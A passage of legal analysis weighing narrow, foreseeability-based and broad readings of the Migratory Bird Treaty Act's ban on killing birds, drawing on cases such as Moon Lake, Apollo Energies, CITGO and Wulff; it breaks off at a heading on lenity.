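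The lawyers denied that this makes "kill" redundant, because a person can hunt a bird without killing it. They quoted a South Carolina congressman who said in the 1918 debate that he did not see why a ban on killing ducks in the fall should stop people in Indiana from hunting them. But this explains why Congress needed "hunt" and "pursue" as well as "kill". To add anything to "take", "kill" has to cover someone like the person who poisons crows and leaves them where they fall.

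M-37050 does cover that person, because a footnote counts intentional killing as a form of "human control" even if the killer never wants the carcass. This is sensible, but control then matters little in the definition. A poisoned crow in a field is no more under anyone's control than a duck in a tank. The difference is that somebody wanted the crow dead, so the narrow reading is really a rule about purpose, and the common-law history supports that rule less directly than M-37050 implies.

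### What Congress was worried about

The best historical evidence for the narrow reading may be the law the Act replaced. The Weeks-McLean Law of 1913 made it illegal to "shoot or by any device kill or seize and capture" migratory birds in the closed season. These are things people do with guns and traps. When a House committee considered the bill to carry out the treaty, the head of the government's wildlife bureau testified that the bill's second paragraph was "practically the same" as existing law. If the new ban was roughly the old one with better constitutional support, it probably didn't cover bird deaths caused by factories.

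Speeches in Congress also support this reading. Senator Smith, who introduced the Act, told the Senate that its only aim was to stop "pothunters" from killing game in the closed season and ruining eggs. Pothunters were people who shot for food or profit and ignored the customs of sport. A congressman who supported the bill said the trouble was people shooting ducks in the southern states and killing them on their nests in Canada.

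The judge in *Moon Lake*, the Colorado case about power lines, had found contrary evidence. Secretary of State Robert Lansing had written to the President that birds were declining partly because farmers were draining swamps, and a congressman mentioned this in the debate. M-37050 answers that Congress dealt with habitat in a different law, the Migratory Bird Conservation Act of 1929, which let the government buy land for sanctuaries. That is a good answer about swamps, but it doesn't settle the case of a bird that dies in a tank, because a sanctuary would not have saved it.

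The same judge had cited a speech about a barefoot boy who "largely through inadvertence" throws a stone at a robin's nest, breaks an egg and ends up in court. M-37050 argues that the boy threw the stone at the nest, and that "inadvertence" meant only that he intended no wrong. This reading seems right. But another congressman dismissed the worry as a fantastic dream, so the exchange is poor evidence for either side.

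In 1918 it was also doubtful whether the federal government could regulate hunting at all. One senator said that any Secretary of Agriculture who made it a crime for a man to shoot game on his own farm should lose his job. The Interior Department's lawyers argued that because regulating hunters was so difficult legally and politically, Congress is unlikely to have meant to regulate every business that kills birds by accident. Nobody appears to have thought otherwise for decades. The first known prosecution for accidental deaths, against Union Texas Petroleum, came in 1973. That year the Fish and Wildlife Service adopted its present definition of "take", and the rules it issued under the heading "Taking" dealt with hunting methods, shooting hours, daily limits and the duty to retrieve crippled birds.

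Fifty years without a prosecution is some evidence of how officials understood the law, but more than forty years of prosecutions followed. M-37050 admits in a footnote that its interpretation is "contrary to the prior practice of this Department", and says that the practice rested on a "slim foundation". The Obama-era opinion had used the same practice as an argument for the broad reading. The department can still be right about the statute, but after reversing itself it can't expect a judge to give much weight to its experience.

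### The sword of Damocles

M-37050 opens by arguing that applying the Act to accidents "hangs the sword of Damocles over a host of otherwise lawful and productive actions". In the ancient story, Damocles had to sit through a banquet under a sword hung by a single hair. M-37050 takes the image from a 1974 dissent by Justice Thurgood Marshall, who observed that such a sword is effective because it hangs, even if it never drops. On this view, fear of prosecution under the Act can discourage lawful work even if prosecutions are rare.

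The lawyers named no project that anyone had abandoned for this reason. They also described the threat as six months in jail and $15,000 for every bird, whereas the government had brought five counts against CITGO for 35 birds. M-37050 doubts that the Fish and Wildlife Service's "voluntary" guidelines for industry were truly voluntary when companies that ignored them risked prosecution, but supporters of the broad reading would say that the risk of prosecution was how the government got companies to protect birds without taking them to court.

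In legal terms, the complaint is that a criminal law must give people of ordinary intelligence fair warning of what it forbids and should not leave prosecutors free to pick their targets. Under the rule of lenity, if a criminal statute is still ambiguous after a court has tried every other method of interpretation, the court should favour the defendant. M-37050 adds that courts should avoid an interpretation that would raise serious constitutional doubts if another is available.

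The argument is strong against the way the government enforced the Act. A wind company could follow every recommendation in the Service's 2012 guidelines and still face charges, because the Service stated in them that it could not absolve anyone. The Service estimated that oil pits killed about 750,000 birds a year, while collisions with building glass killed more than 300 million and cats killed 2.4 billion, yet the government prosecuted oil companies and not cat owners. The department was partly responsible for this problem, however, because it had never finished the rules for a general permit covering accidental deaths.

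Fair warning is a much weaker objection to the broad reading itself than to courts' attempts to limit it. M-37050 concedes that punishing everyone whose activity kills a bird "would be a clear and understandable rule". The limits of liability become unclear once a court tries to exempt drivers and homeowners by asking whether the activity was extra-hazardous, as in *FMC*, or whether the deaths were foreseeable. The lawyers thought foreseeability would not exempt them, because everyone can foresee that windows and cars will kill birds.

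Supporters of the narrow reading had to argue that the clear version of the broad reading would lead to absurd results. Their best point comes from the judge in *Mahler*, who noted that a person who accidentally kills someone is normally not a criminal unless he was at least negligent. It would be strange for Congress to have protected birds more strictly than people.

### A hunter and a demolition crew

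The Fifth Circuit said that a licensed hunter who shoots a protected bird, mistaking it for a legal duck, is guilty because he acted deliberately toward the bird. Ignorance of the species is therefore no defence under the narrow reading, and the hunter would be guilty under the broad reading too.

The outcome is less clear if he identifies the duck correctly but a stray pellet kills a grebe behind it. He would be guilty under M-37050, because he was engaged in an activity whose object was to bring an animal under human control. The Fifth Circuit's wording, which requires a deliberate act done "directly and intentionally" to migratory birds, could be read to cover him or not, since he meant to shoot a migratory bird but not the one that died. If he had been shooting at a rabbit, even M-37050 would be hard to apply, because its explanation refers to controlling "an animal", which includes rabbits,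 but its conclusion covers only actions whose purpose is to take or kill migratory birds.

The hunter might also ask why he is liable for one grebe when a refinery is not liable for 35 birds. Audubon Alaska, a bird conservation group, objects that this discriminates against hunters by holding only them responsible under the Act. The usual answer is that he chose to fire at a bird and can decline to shoot when he isn't sure, but the refinery could also have chosen to put a roof on the tank.

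Suppose a crew is about to demolish a barn, and the foreman knows there are swallow chicks in a nest under the roof. The chicks are certain to die if the work goes ahead, so their deaths would not be accidental in the ordinary sense. Under the narrow reading, the crew still commits no offence, because its purpose is to remove the barn. M-37050 applies the same reasoning to cars, cats and windows, which may kill birds directly and foreseeably even though killing birds is not their purpose.

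If the foreman instead sends someone up a ladder to pull the nest down first, so that the machines can start, he is aiming at the nest, and the Act forbids that without a permit even if he means the chicks no harm. The Fifth Circuit said that a man who spread poisoned grain to drive birds off his property would be guilty under its reading, although he may only have wanted them to leave. A worker who carefully moved the chicks to a box would arguably have captured them. The crew therefore needs a permit to remove the nest but not to let the roof fall on it, which gives the foreman a reason to leave it where it is.

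A defender of the narrow reading can answer that the foreman at least knows in advance what the law requires of him, and that Congress can write a specific rule where it wants one, as it did in 2015 for swallows nesting on bridges in bad repair. But the 2015 law authorised builders to take the swallows. If the Act covers only acts aimed at birds, builders needed that permission only to remove nests on purpose, and could have repaired a bridge around the nests without it.

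## The case for covering foreseeable killings

Under the foreseeability reading, a foreman who lets a barn fall on a nest commits a crime if he knew about the nest, but not if he had no reason to suspect one. As under the broad reading, "kill" covers accidents and prosecutors need not prove a guilty mind, but the defendant must have caused the deaths in a way that a reasonable person would have foreseen. The rule comes from two cases in the Tenth Circuit's territory, one about power lines in Colorado and the other about oil equipment in Kansas.

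### Eagles on the power poles

Moon Lake Electric Association, a rural cooperative, supplied electricity to an oil field near Rangely, Colorado, over 3,096 poles. The area had few trees, so eagles, hawks and owls perched on the poles. A large bird can die if its wingtips touch exposed electrical contacts as it lands or takes off. Insulation prevents this, as do devices that keep birds from perching near the wires. The government alleged that the company had left this inexpensive equipment off 2,450 poles, and that 38 birds of prey were killed or injured in 29 months. The company had also ignored requests to fix the problem, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Colorado Case Boosts Migratory Bird Protection* (1999).

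Prosecutors charged the company over the deaths of twelve golden eagles, four ferruginous hawks and a great horned owl. They brought six counts under the Migratory Bird Treaty Act and seven under the Bald and Golden Eagle Protection Act, which requires the defendant to act "knowingly, or with wanton disregard for the consequences". The company asked the court to dismiss every count, arguing that both laws covered only the kind of thing hunters and poachers do.

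Judge Babcock (1999) refused to dismiss the charges in *United States v. Moon Lake Electric Association Incorporated*. Whether the company meant to kill the birds didn't matter under the 1918 Act, because the Tenth Circuit had held in 1997, in a case about eagle and owl feathers, that the misdemeanour was a strict liability crime. On the kind of conduct covered, he found that of the verbs in the Act and the regulation, only "hunt", "capture", "shoot" and "trap" could apply solely to hunters. He thought, as the Obama-era Solicitor later did, that the narrow reading made "kill" redundant. He added that the Act forbids selling even a bird that died of natural causes, so Congress did not seem very concerned with how a bird had died.

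Babcock also called the Ninth Circuit's distinction between direct and indirect taking "illogical". Babcock argued that whether an activity tends to kill birds is a question about what caused a death, and that courts should not use it to decide which activities the Act covers.

This let him answer the complaint about cars and windows without relying on prosecutors' good will. He wrote that the government must always prove proximate cause beyond a reasonable doubt, which means showing that the deaths were a natural result that someone might reasonably have anticipated. A protected bird's death is "generally not a probable consequence" of driving a car or living in a house with a picture window, so drivers and homeowners would not normally be guilty.

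No jury applied this test to Moon Lake. The company pleaded guilty to three counts under each law, and in August 1999 a court sentenced it to three years' probation and ordered it to pay $100,000 and refit its lines, according to the Department of Justice's *Electric Utility Sentenced for Killing Eagles and Hawks* (1999).

A trial might have shown how much the case depended on whether the court counted deaths per pole or across the whole network. Savidge, Lehman and colleagues later searched a sample of the company's lines and estimated, in *Raptor Electrocution Rates for a Utility in the Intermountain Western United States*, that between 0.0036 and 0.0112 raptors and ravens died per pole per year. They warned that scavengers and long gaps between searches may have biased the figures. At those rates a single pole kills a bird about once in 90 to 280 years, but 2,450 poles kill between 9 and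 27 birds every year, so a death somewhere on the network is close to certain. Babcock compared a whole utility with a single driver, though drivers taken together also kill birds predictably. The best defence of his comparison is that the utility controls all its poles and can fix them, whereas nobody controls all the cars.

### Birds in the heater-treaters

A heater-treater is a steel cylinder, up to 20 feet high, that separates oil from water after a well pumps up the mixture. The ones in the Kansas case had vertical exhaust pipes about nine inches across, and some had slatted openings near the base. Birds crawl in to nest and often cannot get out.

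In December 2005, after an anonymous tip, a Fish and Wildlife Service agent inspected more than a dozen heater-treaters belonging to Apollo Energies and found bird remains in about half of them. Two months later, officers found more than 300 dead birds in equipment across southeast Kansas and identified ten of them as protected species. A government witness said the problem was "brand new to the Service".

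The Service decided to warn the industry before prosecuting anyone. It wrote to 36 oil companies, gave equipment suppliers a poster and spoke at industry meetings. A television station and the Associated Press covered the story. Through the end of 2006 the Service recommended no prosecutions over heater-treaters.

When agents returned in April 2007, they found a dead northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, in Apollo's equipment and four protected birds in heater-treaters belonging to Dale Walker, who did business as Red Cedar Oil. Walker reportedly said, "that's not good". By April 2008 he had put metal caps on his exhaust pipes, but an agent found another protected bird stuck in louvers.

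A magistrate judge convicted Apollo on one count and fined it $1,500. The judge also convicted Walker on two counts, one for 2007 and one for 2008, and fined him $250 for each. In *United States v. Apollo Energies, Inc* (Tymkovich, 2010), the Tenth Circuit upheld Apollo's conviction and Walker's 2008 conviction but reversed his 2007 conviction.

Apollo had known about the problem for nearly a year and a half before the flicker died, and it admitted leaving some pipes uncovered after the Service suggested covering them. But Walker testified without contradiction that he had not known about the problem before the 2007 search. The Service had not written to him, he didn't belong to the trade association it had briefed, and he had not seen the news reports. The magistrate judge had found that oil operators had long known about birds in heater-treaters, but the appeal judges found no substantial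 evidence for this. They said that, on that record, no reasonable person would have concluded that the exhaust pipes would kill migratory birds.

The 2008 bird was different because by then Walker knew that birds crawled into his pipes. He argued that nobody had told him about the louvers. The judges replied that once he knew about the pipes, he could reasonably have foreseen that birds would get trapped in other openings.

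### Cause and notice in place of a guilty mind

Criminal lawyers use "cause" in two senses. A heater-treater is the cause in fact of a bird's death if the bird would have lived without it, but the same is true of every window that a bird hits. Proximate cause is narrower, and excludes results that nobody could reasonably have expected or that some unforeseeable outside event brought about.

The notice requirement comes from the Constitution's guarantee of due process, which prevents the government from convicting people who had no fair chance to obey the law. In *Lambert v. California* (1957), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required people with felony convictions to register with the authorities, because merely being in a place would not prompt a person to ask whether such a rule existed. In a later case, the Court said someone who handles sulphuric acid should expect regulation,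 but a strict liability crime involving pencils or dental floss might be unconstitutional.

Tymkovich called notice and cause "analytically indistinct" here. Both protect a person in Walker's position in 2007, but each replaces a different mental element. If the Act required knowledge, prosecutors would have to prove that the operator knew birds were dying in his equipment. Under the notice rule, they need only show that he had been warned or should have found out. If the Act required negligence, they would have to prove that he failed to take reasonable care. Under proximate cause, they need only show that a reasonable person would have expected the deaths.

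The crime remains strict in other ways. In a footnote, Tymkovich stressed that the defendant must be able to foresee harm to birds but need not know about the Act. Precautions don't seem to be a defence either. Walker had capped his exhaust pipes before the 2008 death, and the judges upheld that conviction without asking whether the caps were a reasonable effort.

The limit comes from the Constitution, so Congress could not remove it by rewriting the Act. The judges also suggested in another footnote that due process would require a mental element if a crime carried severe fines and jail time, but the defendants had not developed that argument. Future defendants could raise it if prosecutors sought $15,000 for every bird. The government has itself relied on the ruling. In its January 2017 opinion, the Department of the Interior cited *Apollo Energies* as its example of courts agreeing that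 the Act covers accidental deaths.

### The first bird and the second

Suppose a Kansas farm buys a new kind of grain dryer that draws in air through a wide pipe on its roof, and in the first spring a chimney swift flies down the pipe and dies. The Tenth Circuit's ruling on Walker's 2007 charge suggests that the farm is not guilty, since nobody had warned it and no other farm had experience with the machine. A prosecutor could answer that everyone knows birds nest in chimneys. That argument would have worked against Walker too, so the court may have been too lenient with him.

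The result could change if the manufacturer had found dead birds while testing the dryer and recommended a screen in the manual. The farm might then be guilty of killing the first swift, even if nobody there had read the manual, because the Tenth Circuit considers what a defendant should have known.

If a second swift dies the following week and the farm has done nothing, the case is as clear as Apollo's. If the farm has put a screen over the pipe and a wren gets in through a hatch at the base, Walker's 2008 conviction suggests that the farm is still guilty. The case is less clear if a hawk dies on the dryer's power cable. The farm could foresee that birds would get trapped in the machine's openings, but perhaps not that one would touch the cable. The judges did not say how generally a court should describe the danger, which could decide the case.

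This doesn't affect a neighbour who buys the same dryer and hasn't heard about the swifts. A warning campaign like the one in Kansas would change that, because it makes later deaths foreseeable to everyone who receives the letter. The drawback is that birds can keep dying without anyone being liable until somebody finds them.

An open oil tank is a much easier case for prosecutors. In the 1970s, courts in Colorado and Utah, which are in the Tenth Circuit along with Oklahoma, heard cases about birds that had died in oil pits. One company pleaded guilty in 1975 over the deaths of 14 ducks and was fined $7,000. An Oklahoma company would struggle to convince a jury that even the first duck's death was unforeseeable.

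### Negligence under another name

Kalyani Robbins, who favours pure strict liability for industry, thinks the Tenth Circuit abolished strict liability while claiming to uphold it (*Paved with Good Intentions*, 2012). Robbins points out that a person is negligent if he fails to guard against a danger he should have known about. If Walker's guilt depends on what he "should have" known about birds in his pipes, the government has to prove something very like negligence.

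She also argues that the judges misapplied both proximate cause and the Supreme Court's notice cases. Proximate cause normally excuses a defendant when an unrelated event intervenes, as when a stranger with a knife kills the defendant's wounded victim in a hospital waiting room, but nothing intervened between Walker's exhaust pipe and the bird. The notice cases, she says, are about whether a person should expect the government to regulate what he is doing, and anyone who drills for oil should expect that. *Lambert* concerned someone who was merely present in a place, whereas Walker was running machinery.

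Robbins's reading of the notice cases is persuasive. The Court asked whether a person would expect rules about acid or pencils, but Tymkovich asked instead whether the person would expect dead birds. Robbins cites three cases from the 1990s in which federal trial courts held mine operators liable for birds that died in cyanide ponds, although, by her account, the operators had no idea this was happening. Under the Tenth Circuit's rule, they would have had a defence to at least the earliest deaths.

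She overstates other parts of her case. She says the government must now warn each operator individually in writing. But the judges also considered whether Walker had heard about the problem from the news or a trade association, which they would have had no reason to do if only a letter counted. She also says Walker did nothing after his warning, but he had capped the exhaust pipes.

Those caps are the best evidence that the Tenth Circuit's rule differs from negligence. In a negligence trial, Walker's lawyer would have argued to the jury that the caps showed reasonable care. Under the Tenth Circuit's rule they did not help him, just as the cannons and guards had not helped FMC. Tymkovich also quoted Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's remark that strict liability does not normally mean liability "for every consequence, however remote". On this view, excluding remote consequences is an ordinary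 part of strict liability, so the courts were not inventing a mental element.

That reply covers people who knew about the danger. For someone who didn't, such as Walker in 2007, the rule gives much the same result as negligence would, and Robbins is right that the difference between them has disappeared. The rule may also give operators less reason to look for hazards. Walker owned the heater-treaters and could have opened them. Under Tymkovich's footnote about what defendants "should have" known, a court could convict an operator who never checks his equipment, but the judges did not ask whether Walker should have inspected his.

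### How foreseeable is foreseeable enough

People who want less prosecution dislike *Apollo Energies* for the opposite reason. Mastic (2014), in *Over-Criminalizing the Migratory Bird Treaty Act*, treats it as part of a troubling trend towards reading the Act broadly in states that are good for wind power. The owner of a wind farm can foresee that turbines will kill some birds, especially once one has died, but he can't close off a turbine the way Walker could cap a pipe.

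According to BW Energy Law's *Court Holds Migratory Bird Treaty Act Does Not Apply to Incidental Takes* (2022), the Fifth Circuit in *CITGO* reversed a trial ruling that was in line with the Tenth Circuit's approach, and objected that a foreseeability test would not protect the owners of cars and cats from liability.

Corcoran (1999), a Justice Department lawyer who supported strict liability, made a similar point about the facts in *Migratory Bird Treaty Act: Strict Criminal Liability for Non-Hunting, Human Caused Bird Deaths*. Writing in his own name, he argued that deaths from collisions with cars, aircraft and towers are more foreseeable and easier to avoid than many of the deaths for which courts had convicted companies. His example was a January night in 1998 when lights attracted birds to radio towers hidden by fog and blowing snow on the Great Plains, and more than 5,000 died. Nobody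 prosecuted the towers' owner, while Moon Lake faced charges over 17 birds.

Defenders of the test can reply that criminal courts deal with foreseeability all the time. In its 1995 Endangered Species Act case, the Supreme Court called proximate cause and foreseeability "ordinary requirements". A jury must also be sure beyond a reasonable doubt, so doubtful cases should end in acquittal. Babcock's version may be narrower than Tymkovich's, because he spoke of a "probable consequence", and many foreseeable consequences are not probable.

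Even the narrower version doesn't protect a homeowner whose picture window kills a thrush every spring. After a few years another death is both foreseeable and probable, and she could prevent it with a net or tape on the glass. Babcock said that living with a picture window would not "normally" result in liability, but he gave no reason to exempt this homeowner.

A narrower rule could apply only to people who could have prevented the deaths at a reasonable cost. It would explain why a power company should insulate its poles and might excuse a wind farm that had already done everything practical. Tymkovich quoted the Supreme Court's 1952 remark about reasonable care but did not make it part of the test. If he had, Walker could have asked a court to decide whether his metal caps were enough, and Robbins would have been right to describe the rule as negligence.

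Robbins and Corcoran both think that courts shouldn't set the limits on liability for accidental bird deaths. Corcoran would leave that to legislation and regulation. Robbins wants the Interior Department to issue rules, or at least a written policy, restricting prosecutions to industrial and commercial activity and to unusually hazardous private activity. Within those categories, she would apply strict liability, whether or not the deaths were foreseeable. Her rule would cover the owner of the radio towers but not the homeowner. A delivery company whose vans hit robins would be harder to place, since it is a business in a regulated trade but endangers birds only as an ordinary driver does.

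## Whether a strict-liability crime can still require an aim

Robbins accused the Tenth Circuit of bringing negligence into a strict-liability offence. Supporters of the broad and foreseeability readings make a similar complaint about the narrow one. They argue that a court that asks whether a company aimed its conduct at birds is asking about intent, which Congress left out of the misdemeanour. Judges on both sides agree that prosecutors need not prove a guilty mind, but they disagree about what prosecutors still have to prove. The judges who acquitted the refinery in the Fifth Circuit's *United States v. CITGO Petroleum Corporation* (2015), for example, accepted that the Act imposes strict liability.

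### Two arguments about one offence

The narrow argument runs as follows:

1. A crime normally has two parts, a prohibited act and a mental element.
2. Strict liability removes the mental element and leaves the act.
3. In this Act, to take or kill a bird is to do something to a bird.
4. Someone who does nothing to a bird has therefore not committed the crime, however many birds die and whatever he knew.

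In M-37050, the Department of the Interior compared the offence to selling alcohol to minors. A shopkeeper who sells beer to a seventeen-year-old is generally guilty even if she thought he was an adult, but she must have sold it. If he steals the beer, strict liability does not make her a seller. On this view, the oil company likewise did not take the ducks that died on its premises.

The comparison works because selling is something people do on purpose, and taking may be too. It is weaker for killing, since frost kills tomatoes and a lorry driver can kill a cyclist he never saw. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Regulations Governing Take of Migratory Birds* (2021), a January rule that the agency revoked within the year, tried to address this problem. It cited a 1913 dictionary that gave "kill" an active sense, "to put to death; to slay", as well as the general sense of depriving of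 life. Officials argued that "kill" should be read as active because the other verbs in the list are. Judge Caproni had relied on homicide cases, where "kill" has its wide meaning, and the officials replied that those cases did not involve a list of related verbs. That is a fair point about the cases, but reading "kill" as active does not make it purposeful, since the lorry driver was active too and had no purpose of killing anyone.

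The argument on the other side also has four steps:

1. Congress wrote the misdemeanour without a mental element.
2. Two people can do the same thing with the same result, and yet only one of them acts "at" birds.
3. The difference between them is what each is trying to achieve, which is a mental element.
4. A court that requires an act aimed at birds therefore puts back what Congress left out.

Against this, the Fifth Circuit quoted a criminal law textbook by Wayne LaFave, who wrote that crimes of affirmative action require "at least an intention to make the bodily movement" that makes up the act. So even a strict-liability crime has a minimal mental requirement, which a man doesn't meet if a stranger pushes his arm. But CITGO meant to send waste water to its tanks, and nothing in LaFave's sentence supports asking what the company was trying to achieve by doing so.

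Logic alone doesn't settle which argument is right. Those who read the Act narrowly are right that a court cannot infer what act is prohibited from the absence of a mental element. But they still have to show that "kill" includes a purpose, as "hunt" does.

### A hunter, a driver and a farmer

Both sides would convict a hunter who shot a woodcock, which the Act protects, after mistaking it in poor light for a grouse, which the Act does not protect. On this point the Fifth Circuit cited a 2005 case in which another appeals court upheld the conviction of a man who killed exotic cats and claimed they were unprotected hybrids.

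The hunter meant to kill a grouse, which is a slight problem for M-37050 because it confines the Act to actions that "have as their purpose the taking or killing of migratory birds". The sensible fix is to say that he aimed at that particular bird, and that strict liability makes his mistake about its species irrelevant. This also answers the objection that strict liability would have no effect under the narrow reading. As the judge in *Mahler* explained, hunters who accidentally kill a protected bird or break the limits on their permits are guilty without proof of intent.

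On the narrow view, a driver who hits a robin has not taken it. On the broad view he has killed it, and the law needs some other way to avoid convicting him, such as the causation test in *Moon Lake*. Most people would not want him convicted. But he could naturally say that he had killed a robin on the way to work, so the example is better evidence about the consequences of the broad reading than about the meaning of "kill."

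If the driver had swerved across the verge to hit a crow, both sides would convict him. A witness could use the tyre marks to distinguish him from the driver who didn't swerve, without knowing what either was thinking. This supports the narrow side because it shows that aim can be a feature of conduct as well as of minds.

The farmer's case is harder. He sprays his field with a lawful insecticide, knowing that geese feed there every evening, and forty geese die. His neighbour scatters poisoned corn to drive the geese away, and forty die there too. Under the Fifth Circuit's reading, which covers poisoned grain, the neighbour is guilty and the farmer is not, although both men spread poison on a field and neither wanted to kill any geese.

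A defender of the narrow reading can point to the materials, since geese eat corn and insecticide is for insects. M-37050 offers some support for judging the act without asking what the person intended, because one passage excludes actions "the plain object of which" is not to bring an animal under human control. But suppose the farmer has no insects and sprays to get rid of the geese. He would be innocent if judged by the plain object of spraying insecticide, which is pest control, but guilty if judged by his purpose. The narrow side presumably wants to convict him, and it can do so only by asking what he wanted.

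Those who read the Act broadly therefore seem right that "directed at birds" sometimes means intent, but that does not make the requirement illegitimate. Hunting or pursuing a bird also requires a purpose, and courts that apply those verbs add nothing to the offence. A crime can impose strict liability as to the bird's species and still require a purpose for another element.

The farmer is guilty under the broad reading, and also under the foreseeability reading because he knew about the geese. In those courts, his best defense would be to cite the Idaho case of Rollins, a farmer whose pesticide killed a flock of geese. The judge dismissed the charges because farmers have a right to know when "common farming practices carried on for many years in the community" are criminal. But Rollins had taken due care, which would be harder to claim for a farmer who sprays where he knows geese feed.

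In 2021, the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service answered Caproni, who had found it difficult to think of conduct that "kill" covers but "hunt" and "take" do not. One of its two examples was a farmer who poisons birds to save her crops. According to the Service, she kills the birds without taking them because she never gets physical control of them. This reasoning abandoned the view in M-37050 that intentional killing is itself a form of human control. It also departed from the Fifth Circuit, which had described poisoning a field as taking.

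Their other example was a road crew that kills chicks while using machinery to destroy nests under a bridge. The crew wants the nests gone and may well be sorry about the chicks. If the crew "kills" them under the Act, then a person can break the law by killing birds whose deaths he did not seek, provided he aimed the machine at their nests. The 2021 rule referred to actions "directed at" birds, nests or eggs, while M-37050 had also referred to purpose, and the difference may matter in a case like this one.

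### Hawk talons and the word "knowingly"

The text of the Act gives few clues about aim, so both sides look to what Congress did later. Two of the most useful cases are about selling birds. In one, described by Jenkins (1997) in *Criminal Prosecution and the Migratory Bird Treaty Act*, a Fish and Wildlife Service agent bought a necklace from Robert Wulff that contained the talons of two protected species, the red-tailed hawk and the great-horned owl. In 1983 a grand jury charged Wulff with selling protected birds, a felony that then had no mental element.

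In *United States v. Wulff* (1985), the Sixth Circuit held that the Act's felony provision violated the Constitution because it had no mental element. A person with "a completely innocent state of mind" could face two years in prison, a $2,000 fine and the lasting damage of a felony record. The judges thought Congress had probably left out the mental element by oversight.

In 1982, Edward Engler met an undercover agent at a "trapper's rendezvous" in Pennsylvania. The agent posed as a dealer in items like bear claws and raccoon tails, and Engler later sold him and his colleagues protected birds and bird parts. In *United States v. Engler* (1986), the Third Circuit upheld the felony provision that the Sixth Circuit had found unconstitutional. It relied on a Supreme Court case about unregistered hand grenades, reasoning that a person would hardly be surprised to learn that capturing and selling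 protected wildlife is not an innocent act. The court also considered a $2,000 fine relatively small. Judge Higginbotham agreed with the result because the evidence showed that Engler knew what he was doing, but he would have required some proof of intent for a felony.

Congress responded in 1986 by adding "knowingly" to the felony. The Senate committee's report explained that prosecutors would not have to prove that a seller knew that the sale was illegal or that the Act protected the bird. Jenkins concluded that the amendment had not resolved the courts' disagreement, because the new offence still looked much like the one the Sixth Circuit had rejected.

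Supporters of the broad reading, including the Obama-era Solicitor, infer that Congress considered mental elements in 1986, added one to the felony and chose to leave the misdemeanour without any. The felony also covers taking a bird "with intent to sell", which shows that Congress knew how to write a purpose into this part of the law. But the *Mahler* judge thought Congress had only closed a loophole that might have prevented prosecutions of commercial traffickers.

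*Mahler* is the better guide here. Wulff and Engler both made deliberate sales, so neither court had reason to ask whether a person can commit the offence without acting toward a bird. The amendment confirms that the misdemeanour needs no guilty knowledge, which supporters of the narrow reading already accept, but it does not define taking or killing.

*Wulff* may matter more to the refinery for its reasoning about penalties. When the Sixth Circuit accepted in 1984 that the misdemeanour was a strict-liability crime, the maximum fine was $500. It is now $15,000, more than seven times the felony fine that troubled the judges in *Wulff*. The comparison is incomplete, because a misdemeanour carries less disgrace and a shorter prison term than a felony, but a company facing several counts could still argue that the fine is too heavy for a strict-liability crime.

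In 1998 Congress changed the law to forbid taking birds with the aid of bait only if the person "knows or reasonably should know" that the area is baited. Before then, most courts convicted hunters who shot over bait without knowing it was there, although the Fifth Circuit required some degree of knowledge and in 1988 called itself "unique among the Circuits" for doing so. Lawyers who read the Act broadly see the same pattern as in 1986, when Congress softened one offence and left the others strict. Those who read it narrowly answer that everyone shooting over bait is already aiming at birds, so the change doesn't help courts decide cases about oil tanks.

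That answer is right but incomplete, because the amendment creates an anomaly if the broad reading has no foreseeability limit. A refinery would be guilty of killing ducks it could not have known about, even though a hunter who could not have known about bait is no longer guilty of the baiting offense. The foreseeability reading avoids this anomaly. In *Apollo Energies*, Tymkovich asked what the oil operators knew or should have known about birds in their equipment. That is close to the standard Congress wrote for bait, but the difficulty for his reading is that Congress wrote that standard only for bait.

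### Live fire in the Pacific

In *Center for Biological Diversity v. Pirie* (2002), a federal trial court in Washington, D.C., held that live-fire military exercises in the Pacific violated the Act because they killed birds, although the birds were not the targets. Congress responded that year by directing the Secretary of the Interior, in the defence authorisation law for fiscal 2003, to write regulations exempting the armed forces from liability for "the incidental taking of migratory birds" while they prepare for combat. An appeals court vacated the *Pirie* judgment as moot in January 2003, so it has no binding force.

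The words "incidental taking" are the best evidence from this episode for reading the law broadly. Congress plainly thought the phrase meant something. But if "take" covers only deliberate acts against birds, an incidental taking is impossible, and Congress exempted the armed forces from a crime that could not occur.

The Department of the Interior replied with the Supreme Court's maxim that Congress does not "hide elephants in mouseholes", meaning that it does not make large changes to a law in minor provisions. Like the Fifth Circuit's answer, this answers only the claim that the exemption enlarged the Act. A better reply is that Congress used the wording of the judgment that threatened the exercises. M-37050 itself has "incidental take" in its title, though it denies that the Act prohibits any. But Congress used the phrase to grant an exemption, not to deny that the offence exists.

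### The Endangered Species Act

The Endangered Species Act of 1973 defines "take" as to "harass, harm, pursue, hunt, shoot, wound, kill, trap, capture, or collect". The Fish and Wildlife Service's definition of "take" under the 1918 Act is the same list without "harass" and "harm", which is why the Fifth Circuit put so much weight on those two words.

The Supreme Court considered the longer list in *Babbitt v. Sweet Home* (1995). Landowners and logging interests had challenged an Interior Department regulation that defined "harm" to include habitat changes that actually killed or injured wildlife. The Court upheld the regulation 6–3. The Fifth Circuit later took its definition of "take" from Justice Scalia's dissent.

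Both sides can cite the majority's opinion. The footnote that the Fifth Circuit cited about "kill" makes a weaker claim than the court's summary of it. The majority wrote there that most of the verbs in the list refer to deliberate actions more often than "harm" does, which leaves room for some killings that are not deliberate. In the main text, the majority named "wound" and "kill" among the verbs that do not require a direct application of force.

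The majority also criticised the lower court for reading a requirement of purpose into the list when the Endangered Species Act punishes anyone who violates it "knowingly". A supporter of the broad reading can argue that if judges may not require purpose where Congress required only knowledge, they have even less right to require it for a misdemeanour where Congress required no mental state. A supporter of the narrow reading can answer that the Court was interpreting a list that contained "harm", and that a list without that word may still require purpose.

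The passage on permits helps the broad side most. In 1982 Congress amended the Endangered Species Act to allow permits for taking that is "incidental to, and not the purpose of" a lawful activity. The majority thought this strongly suggested that Congress understood the original ban to cover indirect taking. The broad side draws the same kind of inference from the 2002 exemption for the armed forces. The 1982 amendment set up a general permit system inside the statute, whereas the exemption covered one activity and was part of a defence law. Still, the Supreme Court has endorsed this kind of inference, so the Fifth Circuit dismissed the argument from the exemption too quickly.

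The drowned ducks are still a difficult case. "Harm" must add something to the Endangered Species Act, and one plausible reading is that it adds injury through lost habitat, while "kill" covers animals that die in a tank. The Ninth Circuit's logging decision fits this reading because it distinguished poisoning from the loss of forest.

### Lenity and *Loper Bright*

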